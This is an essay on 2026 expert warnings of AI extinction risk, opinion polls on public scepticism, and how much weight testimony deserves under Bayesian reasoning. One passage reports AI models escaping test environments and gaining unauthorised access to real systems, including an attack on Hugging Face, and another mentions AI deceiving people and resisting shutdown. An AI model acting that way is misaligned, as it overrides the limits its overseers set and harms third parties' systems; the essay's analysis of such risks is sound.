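# Expert warnings about AI and public scepticism: how much weight each deserves

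## What the warnings say and how the public has answered them

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some of these harms already occur, such as fraud with cloned voices and break-ins by automated hacking tools. Others would require systems more capable than any in public use. Safety researchers work at universities, nonprofits, government institutes and the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

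Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a modern AI model on enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output improves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The resulting model can behave well in every test and still behave differently in a situation the tests did not cover.

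Superintelligence means an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, including designing further AI systems. Extinction risk is the probability, over a stated period, that AI causes the death of all humans. The usual argument is that if a company builds superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, the system may pursue aims that conflict with human survival, and people may be unable to stop it because it out-thinks them. Many people who give these warnings also expect AI systems to take over the research that improves AI, a process they call recursive self-improvement. This would leave little time to notice and correct a mistake. Sceptics think the warnings are false, exaggerated or not worth acting on.

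### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers choose sober words for the press but express fear in private.

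Coxon criticised the two companies for different reasons. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his account, understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly as they would. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports these criticisms and his appeal to other researchers to call for different conditions. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, but he did not call it fake. He left two months before his equity would have vested, he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

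Resignations of this kind had happened before, but many observers were surprised that people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are more concerned. In his view, researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, a third safety researcher at the company, called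 Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

The posts differ in what they assert. Coxon described a belief that his colleagues hold, without putting a number on it. Hubinger gave a number and a time period. Marks gave no number and widened the outcome to include disasters short of extinction. Hubinger and Marks were in a position to confirm Coxon's report of what Anthropic's staff believe, and their posts leave little reason to doubt that some senior people at the company hold this fear. The posts were much less helpful in showing whether the fear is correct. Axios urged its readers to take the warnings seriously but also called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

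Marks pointed to incidents that outsiders could check. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart over the summer that some of their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One incident was a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both developers paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. These incidents did not threaten human survival, and the warnings concern future systems rather than the models now on sale. But the incidents are relevant to a narrower part of the argument, because nobody had told the models to break into those systems.

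### Earlier warnings and their reach

Coxon was repeating what better-known people had said before him. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI and who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, a range that overlaps with Hubinger's figure. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products"; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, left the same month. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. In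 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a post warning that "the world is in peril". By then AI safety resignation letters were familiar enough to be mocked. PC Gamer quoted a commenter who called them "a distinct literary genre" and expected an anthology by the end of the year.

The largest collective statement before Coxon's post came on 28 July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies wrote that their firms could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international cooperation on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. An early version of the site listed 1,171 signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison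 put the number at 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies.

This letter makes a weaker claim than Coxon's post, though news accounts often list the two together. Its signatories ask for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary. They do not ask for a pause, and the letter does not mention extinction or give a probability. Some signatories went further in their attached personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race" and of what people must do "to survive". Others wrote about competition, regulation or cyberattacks. Counting the letter as 1,300 endorsements of Hubinger's 10% therefore attributes to most of the signatories a claim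 they never wrote.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million in its first two days. Coxon's post drew far more, and had passed 150 million views by 10 September. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the number of people who saw each one is smaller. Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

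Seniority cannot explain this, since Hinton and Sutskever were far more senior. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. Between Hinton's departure and Coxon's, Americans had turned against data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, and a public already angry with the industry was readier to hear the worst about it. This fits the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which shows that opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, among largely the same people. Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein named an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, so still more people hear it. This can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one, so the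 150 million views are almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right, and they are no reason to believe him over Sharma, who said much the same thing to a far smaller audience.

### Four things that "dismissal" can mean

Much of the argument after September assumed that ordinary people dismiss such warnings, and many individuals did. Harici, a Turkish news site, summarised replies to Coxon holding that a species that has existed for hundreds of thousands of years will not fall to a "text prediction model". Other critics said the companies were hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Anthropic's current staff more shocking than the resignation.

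These reactions, though grouped together as dismissal, are largely unrelated. One person may think the chance of extinction is negligible, whoever asserts it. Another may doubt the speaker's competence, because someone can know how to train a model without knowing what superintelligence would do. A third may doubt the speaker's sincerity, since even a highly competent speaker can exaggerate for money or attention. A fourth may accept the claim and trust the speaker, but still consider the matter much less important than the price of housing. The first person needs evidence of the danger, but that evidence would not change the view of the fourth, who already believes in the danger and has other things to worry about.

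Polls can help to tell these responses apart, provided one looks at what each pollster asked.

### How many people disbelieve the claim

The poll closest to Coxon's post began five days after it. Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Almost three times as many people saw at least a moderate risk as saw a very small one or none.

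Quinnipiac University got a similar result from a softer question in a national poll of adults published on 30 September. It asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. CBS News and the pollster YouGov asked a still milder question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Such harm includes outcomes far less serious than extinction, such as theft from a bank account, so this result supports the other two only loosely.

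The lowest figure predates the episode. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that The Argument, a US magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The polls' questions set different thresholds, so the other 73% are not necessarily disbelievers, and the difference between 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% does not show that fear surged over the summer. A listener who accepts Hubinger's estimate and puts extinction within a decade at 12% could, with the same belief, tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell Public First that the risk is significant or moderate. She should still answer no if The Argument asks whether extinction is likely, because 12% is not likely.

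Roughly a quarter of American adults, then, flatly disbelieve the warnings. It is much harder to establish whether Coxon changed many minds. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll, but that question was not about survival. The most useful comparison over time comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans the same question since 2023 about their concern that AI will cause the end of humanity. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows concern among liberals rising from 42% to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

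That divergence matters for reading all of these figures, because conservatives and liberals saw the same resignations and incidents but only one side changed its views. Other surveys show the same split. On the Politico question, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll run with The Economist from 18 to 21 September. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that Democrats had more confidence than Republicans in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest (56% against 45%), but less by August 2026 (44% against 56%). President Trump has played down the existential danger and promoted AI as an economic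 priority, so some answers to questions about extinction may now reflect people's views of him.

### Trust in the people who give the warnings

Doubt about the sincerity of the warnings is common but is a minority view. Public First asked its sample about AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half said the leaders genuinely believe this, and 26% said such statements are marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The question was about the heads of companies, so the result does not show what people think of a researcher who has just resigned or a professor with no company ties.

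Quinnipiac's figures on trust do not contradict this, because distrust of AI companies does not show that people disbelieve what the companies say about risk. Only 3% of its respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. But someone can think that an executive sincerely fears his own product and, for that very reason, not trust him with it. If the two polls' samples represent the same public, at least 48% of people distrust the leaders without thinking the warnings are marketing, since 74% distrust the leaders and only 26% take the warnings for marketing.

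Pollsters have measured views on competence less directly. The best evidence comes from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, who surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and compared AI scientists with climate scientists and with scientists in general. Respondents rated each group on credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct errors, and benefit to people like themselves. On a five-point scale, AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness, just under the midpoint, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and between 3.56 and 3.60 for scientists in general. AI scientists also scored lower on freedom from bias and on sharing the respondent's values, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*.

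AI scientists scored worst on unintended consequences, at 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, against 2.99 for climate scientists. The public marks them down chiefly because it thinks their work produces dangerous side effects. That is close to what Coxon, Hubinger and Marks say about it, so the low scores suggest that the public does not reject the experts' warnings. AI researchers who warn about AI may well be building it, whereas climate scientists did not cause the warming they warn about. The survey does not separate AI scientists who warn from those who build, or from the many who do both. The researchers also found that political ideology explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in views of AI, compared with 31% for climate science. Dror Walter, the lead author, said that AI had not become politicised "at least not yet", and the partisan gaps of 2026 suggest that he was right to be cautious.

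For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025 and asked whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results. Respondents put university researchers first, followed by international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. People who knew the least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted academics. The ranking suggests that many people weigh independence when they judge a source, and that company staff, who have the closest view of the systems, start at a disadvantage with most listeners.

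### Believing the warning and ranking it low

The Argument's June 2026 poll gives the clearest support for the least discussed response, which is to believe the warnings without treating AI as a leading political issue. While 27% of its voters thought extinction from AI likely, only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of the sample called extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. By subtraction, about 2% of voters thought extinction likely and also named AI, which is roughly 7% of those who thought it likely. Among everyone else the share was between 5% and 6%, so voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined to prioritise AI, and rounding makes even that small difference uncertain.

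Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, explains this by saying that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see the effects in their own lives, and that their opinion can then change quickly. He compares it with abortion in the United States, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular but gave little idea of the electoral damage until the court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would have the same effect for AI. The poll predates the July letter and Coxon's post, so the 6% may be out of date.

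People can want action on AI while giving it low priority. They can support a safety standard without giving anything up, but to place AI among their top two issues they have to leave out others, such as wages or health care. In the Annenberg panel, 68% said in June and July that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said that AI is developing too fast. Support for the strongest measures depends heavily on the options offered. When Public First asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options,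 including slowing down, and 47% preferred to slow down, while only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it.

### What an answer about extinction can reveal

Someone who was almost certain that AI would kill everyone, and believed it the way she believes her lease ends in June, would have reason to rethink her pension, her career and perhaps whether to have children. It is hard to picture 17% of American adults doing so. Either they hold the belief more loosely or their answer did not mean what it appears to mean.

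The wording allows for the second possibility. Public First set no time limit, so an answer may cover the next five years or thousands of years. The question also asked whether AI *could* destroy humanity, and a respondent can be almost certain that something could happen without expecting it to. "Moderate" is also ambiguous, since one person may mean 5% and another 40%. Hubinger's statement includes a number and a time period, and none of the poll answers can confirm or contradict it.

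One poll also suggests that people answer questions about extinction according to their general feeling about AI. Bryson Gillette described "superhuman AI" to respondents, then asked whether each of six risks was a good reason not to build it. Human extinction and AI becoming impossible to control were each called a good reason by 66%, the replacement of human decision-making and the concentration of power by 65%, and the transformation of society and its values, the least persuasive, by 61%. If people had weighed each risk separately, extinction should have stood out, and 23% would hardly have called it a bad reason. The description may also have influenced the answers, since it included the claim that many AI researchers think a rapid jump to superhuman systems is possible.

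People who agree with one statement about AI may also agree with its opposite. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% said that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% said it will have valuable ones. If the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible, but a headline based on either number alone would be misleading.

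Still, the answers show some consistency over time. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the United States, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 none. It was 0.66 for how often people said they used AI, a factual question. People's general outlook on AI is therefore about as steady as their reports of using it. The panel had no question on extinction, and opinions on such a remote event may well be less stable.

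Ignorance alone does not explain the fear either. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what current AI can do, and 79% of high scorers considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This comparison is imperfect because the test included questions on whether AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and a person who accepts those two points already partly shares the safety researchers' view. People who rated themselves as experts, or who worked in AI, were more favourable than average to unrestricted development.

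Even someone who fears for human survival may have in mind a different danger from the one Coxon described. Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73% who expressed concern would include people who fear a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and people who fear a superintelligence that escapes control, since both would threaten human survival. To find out how many people share Hubinger's belief, a pollster would have to specify the mechanism and the decade, ask for a probability, and ask what respondents would give up to lower it.

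## How much a warning should change a listener's mind

Few people who read Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction could test his reasons themselves. They could rely only on the fact that someone in his position had made the estimate. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony, which means someone's word offered as a reason to believe what he says.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares the listener to a juror who did not see the crime. The juror cannot check the witnesses' accounts against her own memory, but she can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how well he sees. Some philosophers hold that an assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it even if she knows nothing about the speaker. Goldman points out that when two specialists contradict each other, the hearer would have the same reason to believe both, so she still needs a way to judge how much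 weight each one's word deserves.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, supplies the measure. It is simplest in the form of odds. A probability of 2% means 2 chances for and 98 against, or odds of 1 to 49. The rule is then:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Let H be the disputed claim that AI developed along present lines would kill everyone. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a specialist asserts H if H is true, divided by the probability that she asserts it if H is false. Goldman's formula uses what the specialist believes, but a listener hears only what she asserts, and so has to consider her sincerity as well as her competence.

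Suppose a competent researcher would have an 80% chance of believing H if it were true and a 16% chance if it were false. If she always says what she believes, her warning has a likelihood ratio of 80 divided by 16, which is 5. A researcher who would be equally likely to believe H in either case has a ratio of 1, however honest he is. Now suppose the competent researcher would also assert H half the time when she did not believe it, for money or attention. She would then have a 90% chance of asserting H if it were true and a 58% chance if it were false, so her ratio would fall to about 1.6. If she would warn whether or not H were true, her ratio would be 1 and her warning would provide no evidence, even if it were correct. Likewise, a sceptic's dismissal provides no evidence if he would dismiss any warning about any technology.

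Reticence does less damage than exaggeration. If only one believer in ten speaks up, and nobody asserts H without believing it, the two probabilities fall to 8% and 1.6% and the ratio is still 5. A colleague's silence would then be very weak evidence against H, lowering the odds of H by less than 7%.

Interests can also distort a sincere person's judgement. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A favourable conclusion in a company-sponsored study is therefore weak evidence that the drug works, even if nobody lied.

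If a listener gives H a prior of 2% and hears a warning with a likelihood ratio of 5, her odds rise from 1:49 to 5:49, or about 9%. A second, independent warning of the same strength raises them to 25:49, or about 34%. If the second speaker only repeats the first, she stays at 9%. The prior matters as much as the warnings do. After both independent warnings, someone who started at 0.1% would reach only 2.4%, and someone who started at 20% would reach 86%. Two people can therefore hear the same specialists, trust them equally and still disagree widely.

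Hubinger did not flatly assert H, of course. He gave it a probability, and a researcher whose estimates of 10% are well calibrated will mostly be giving them to disasters that never happen. The rule still applies, but the listener has to ask how much more likely someone in his position would be to say "more than 10%" if H were true. That ratio is probably smaller than the ratio for a flat assertion. (Combining several people's percentages is a separate problem.)

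### When a second voice counts

Goldman uses the same arithmetic to argue against simply counting how many experts agree. When two specialists both believe H, the listener multiplies the first one's ratio by a second ratio, which is the probability that the second specialist agrees with the first if H is true, divided by the probability that he agrees if H is false.

Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who adopts the guru's opinions only 40% of the time, provided he is just as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

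A second person's agreement adds evidence only if he had some chance of avoiding the first person's mistakes. He might have made his own observations, or looked for flaws in the first person's reasons and found none. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student, Chad, who checks Beth's answer in a logic exam before copying it, and who catches half of her mistakes. He is certain to agree with her if she is right and agrees half the time if she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that her answer is right. In the example above, a colleague who checked the first warning this well would move the listener from 9% to about 17%, compared with 34% for a fully independent warning.

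People can depend on each other in this sense without having met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time, and one woman who uses an equally reliable method based on head movements. If nobody misapplies either method and the two give different answers, a listener should consider the two answers equally likely, even though millions of people gave one of them. Once the listener knows one strut-watcher's answer, she can predict all the others. Barnett's general test is that an opinion adds nothing if the listener could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions she had already heard.

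His condition that nobody makes a mistake is unrealistic for an argument about superintelligence. If a hundred researchers work through the same argument and all accept it, a simple logical error becomes less likely. But their agreement offers little protection against a false assumption they all share. The same is true of a hundred sceptics who all assume that a language model can only ever imitate its training data.

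The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener may presume experts formed their views independently until she has evidence that they didn't. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same few colleagues. He thought a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

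### Can followers be good judges?

In *When experts disagree* (2007), the philosopher David Coady gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. He accepts that it is often a bad idea, but denies that a dependent opinion is always worthless. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his objection with a weather forecaster who predicts a cold day. Several sensible people who know his record believe him. They could not have made the forecast themselves, and they would have believed him even if he had been wrong this time, so they are non-discriminating reflectors. But they may be good judges of forecasters, so learning that they trust this one gives a stranger more reason to trust him too.

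Coady uses the term "meta-expertise" for the ability to tell whose work deserves belief. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now* under the same title, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists took their view from a few colleagues, they know their field well enough to tell whose work to believe, so the majority's acceptance is still a strong reason for a layperson to accept that view.

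Barnett's answer to a similar argument by Jennifer Lackey removes most of the conflict. When Chad copies Beth's answer, he shows that he judged her reliable, which is new information only if people didn't already know it. His good opinion of her would count just as much if he were ill on the day of the exam and copied nothing.

Coady is right, then, that endorsement can carry weight, but that weight is limited. Suppose a listener thinks a researcher is equally likely to be a good judge of H or a useless one. A good judge would assert H 80% of the time if it were true and 8% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 10. A useless judge would assert it 40% of the time either way. The researcher's warning then has a ratio of 2.5 for her. Endorsements from people who know his work can raise this towards 10 but never past it, however many there are, because they can only convince her that he is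 a good judge, and good judges make mistakes. Warnings from two good judges who worked independently would have a combined ratio of 100.

The endorsers must also be able to recognise good judges. Huang, in *Track Records*, tested this in a computer simulation where scientists estimate the bias of a coin by tossing it, and everyone can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In one version the scientists relied only on their own tosses, and in another they also considered the beliefs of colleagues with the best records. The scientists who listened to each other ended up less accurate, and their esteem became a poorer guide to who was right, because the group settled too early on the opinions of a few people. Real sciences have more ways of correcting themselves than this model does, but the result still weakens the presumption that specialists who work closely together will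 know whom to believe.

### A thousand signatures and a thousand sceptical posts

Counting the people on each side is badly misleading when the numbers are large. Suppose that each of 1,000 signatures on a letter has a likelihood ratio of 1.01, meaning that each person is 1% more likely to sign if the letter's claim is true than if it is false. If the signatures were fully independent, their ratios would multiply to about 21,000, and a listener who started at 2% should end at 99.8%. A thousand independent posts that were equally weak evidence against the claim would take her from 2% to about one in a million. Neither result is believable, and nearly all of the movement comes from assuming independence.

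The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* endorsed the same text and worked for a small number of companies, where many of them would have seen the same internal results and heard the same arguments, so their judgements were not fully independent. Their agreement still deserves more weight than that of a guru's followers, since anyone who thought the letter foolish could have left it unsigned. Some of them work on automating AI research and could judge from their own experience whether it is close. The letter therefore contains a good deal of partly independent evidence on that question, though the list of signatories leaves out anyone who read the text and declined. The letter doesn't address extinction, so the signatures add very little evidence about it.

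A thousand replies telling Jacob Coxon that a text prediction model cannot end a species should barely change a listener's mind. Most of the people who wrote them have never studied the question and would have written the same thing if the danger were real. Each such reply has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and so do all of them together. A single sceptic who had examined one of the summer's break-ins and shown that the model was following an instruction after all would count for more than the other 999. Similarly, a single signatory who published measurements of how much research his company had automated would add more than another several hundred names.

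### How opinions spread without evidence

Even when people reason well, the agreement of a large crowd can be weak evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something new. Each has a private piece of evidence that is more likely to be right than wrong, and each can see what the earlier people chose but not why. Ann follows her own evidence. If Bob's evidence agrees with Ann's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both Ann and Bob adopt, Carol should adopt too, even when her own evidence is against it, because their choices outweigh it. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her evidence. Everyone after her is in the same position and does the same. Economists call this an information cascade.

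If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, about one cascade in four settles on the wrong choice. Seeing a thousand people in a row adopt gives an onlooker a likelihood ratio of only about 3, the same as seeing just Ann and Bob adopt. If the thousand had shared their evidence and not just their choices, they would almost certainly have found the right answer. Specialists on both sides therefore have a good reason to publish the observations behind their conclusions.

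Cascades of refusal also happen. Bikhchandani and his co-authors cite research on transplant patients who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. People who ignore a warning because everyone else seems to be ignoring it may be making the same mistake. A little new evidence can reverse a cascade, because even a long one depends on a few early choices.

Lichtenberg explains the reach of Coxon's post as an availability cascade, which works partly through repetition, because people judge an event more probable when examples come to mind easily. It also works through what Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call a reputational cascade, in which people seek approval by endorsing what looks like the dominant view, or at least no longer contradicting it, whatever they privately think. This can happen in a small group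 as easily as in a whole country. An AI researcher may find it awkward to call the fear of extinction overblown among friends who all share it, or to admit to the fear among friends who all laugh at it. In both cases the researcher becomes more likely to say the expected thing even if it is false, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

A person who knows little about a risk has good reason to be guided by others, and Kuran and Sunstein do not treat cascades as a sign of stupidity or falsehood. They blame cascades for costly scares over minor risks, such as the alarm about Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. But they also say that campaigns that set off cascades often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they cite the struggle for black civil rights as an example. People who borrow the idea tend to remember only the scares. The investor Marc Andreessen, for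 instance, calls it the most important idea he has come across in 20 years, but his *Availability Cascades* introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with mostly imaginary "hobgoblins".

A listener who learns that a warning spread through a cascade, in which people repeated it because others had, should stop counting the repeaters as separate evidence. She has no reason to make her probability lower than it would have been if she had heard only the original speakers.

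### Deferring, taking advice and thinking for oneself

Philosophers disagree about how far a listener should give up her own judgement to someone who knows more. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, argues for full deference, in which the authority's word replaces the listener's other reasons rather than being weighed against them. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out the main argument for this position before rejecting it. A listener who is wrong more often than the authority will make mistakes at her own higher rate in the cases where she overrules him, so she can match his record only by following him every time. In the words of the philosopher John Hardwig, "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats learn to predict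 green always, and so are right 75% of the time. People predict green on about three-quarters of the trials and red on the rest, which makes them right only about 63% of the time.

Lackey objects that full deference would make it rational to believe outrageous things. A churchgoer who takes her pastor as an authority on morality would have to believe him if he said that women are morally inferior to men, because she has set aside all her evidence against it. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can show that someone is not an authority. Lackey answers that the listener has to weigh a claim against what she already knows to notice that it is outrageous, and full deference rules this out. A better policy for reaching the truth would be to follow the authority except when his claim is highly doubtful.

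Full deference to specialists serves a listener well when they agree, as they do on the date of the next eclipse. They disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, which Geoffrey Hinton takes seriously and others think negligible. A listener who cannot follow the technical argument cannot adopt both views, and full deference does not let her weigh one against the other. Her conclusion therefore depends on which specialist she picks, and she has to pick without understanding what they disagree about.

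The opposite policy is to think for oneself, and the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* makes a careful case for it. In its example, a listener named Arthur hears two speakers, one with much more authority than the other. At first, he reasonably gives more credence to the speaker with more authority. But if both then present full technical cases, with references, and the cases are equally good, the speakers' authority should no longer make much difference to him, because it was useful as a sign that good arguments existed and he now has the arguments.

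This is sound advice for anyone who can do what Arthur does, but our listener can't. Goldman calls statements that only a specialist can check "esoteric", and she can't check the esoteric premises of the argument about alignment or whether its conclusion follows from them. If she judges by the argument alone, she will be judging by how plausible it sounds to her, and a machine that kills everyone sounds far-fetched. She can still think for herself about the parts that need no training, such as whether OpenAI and Anthropic did report that their models broke into other companies' systems.

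Lackey proposes treating specialists as advisers. Their word is evidence to be weighed with everything else the listener knows, as jurors weigh the experts whom each side calls. This fits Bayes' rule, which updates the prior rather than discarding it, by an amount that depends on the specialist's likelihood ratio. The proposal also handles disagreement, since opposing testimony is more evidence to weigh. Lackey adds that a listener who cannot tell which adviser is more reliable can still tell which one explains the matter more clearly, listens better and is more open-minded.

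A patient, lucid speaker may still be wrong about superintelligence, and Goldman warns that skilled debaters can appear better informed than they are. He discusses five kinds of sign that a novice can use to judge an expert, and finds difficulties with most of them. When listeners who cannot follow the argument treat specialists as advisers, the likelihood ratio they assign to a warning will often be close to 1, and they should change their minds only modestly.

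But a listener can question advisers, which helps her judge their independence even when it doesn't help her judge their competence. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who correctly tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer without having seen his test results. A colleague who had seen them mentioned the diagnosis in passing and gave no reasons, so Matilda has no answer if the patient asks what the scan showed. A listener can likewise ask a safety researcher who warns of extinction, or a sceptic who dismisses it, what they have seen or worked out themselves. She may be unable to judge the answer, but she can notice when the speaker is only repeating someone else.

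## Who has expertise on the danger from AI

A researcher's firsthand knowledge usually covers only part of a warning. Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, which would not have taught him how an epidemic spreads or how fast a government can shut down a data centre. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, treats it as uncontroversial that each expert is an expert only in some domain, so whether Coxon is an expert depends on the question.

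### The claims inside the warning

The statement "AI could kill everyone within a decade" contains at least four claims: that developers will build systems far more capable than people within that time, that they will be unable to control those systems, that a system outside human control could kill everyone, and that companies, governments and armies will not stop it first.

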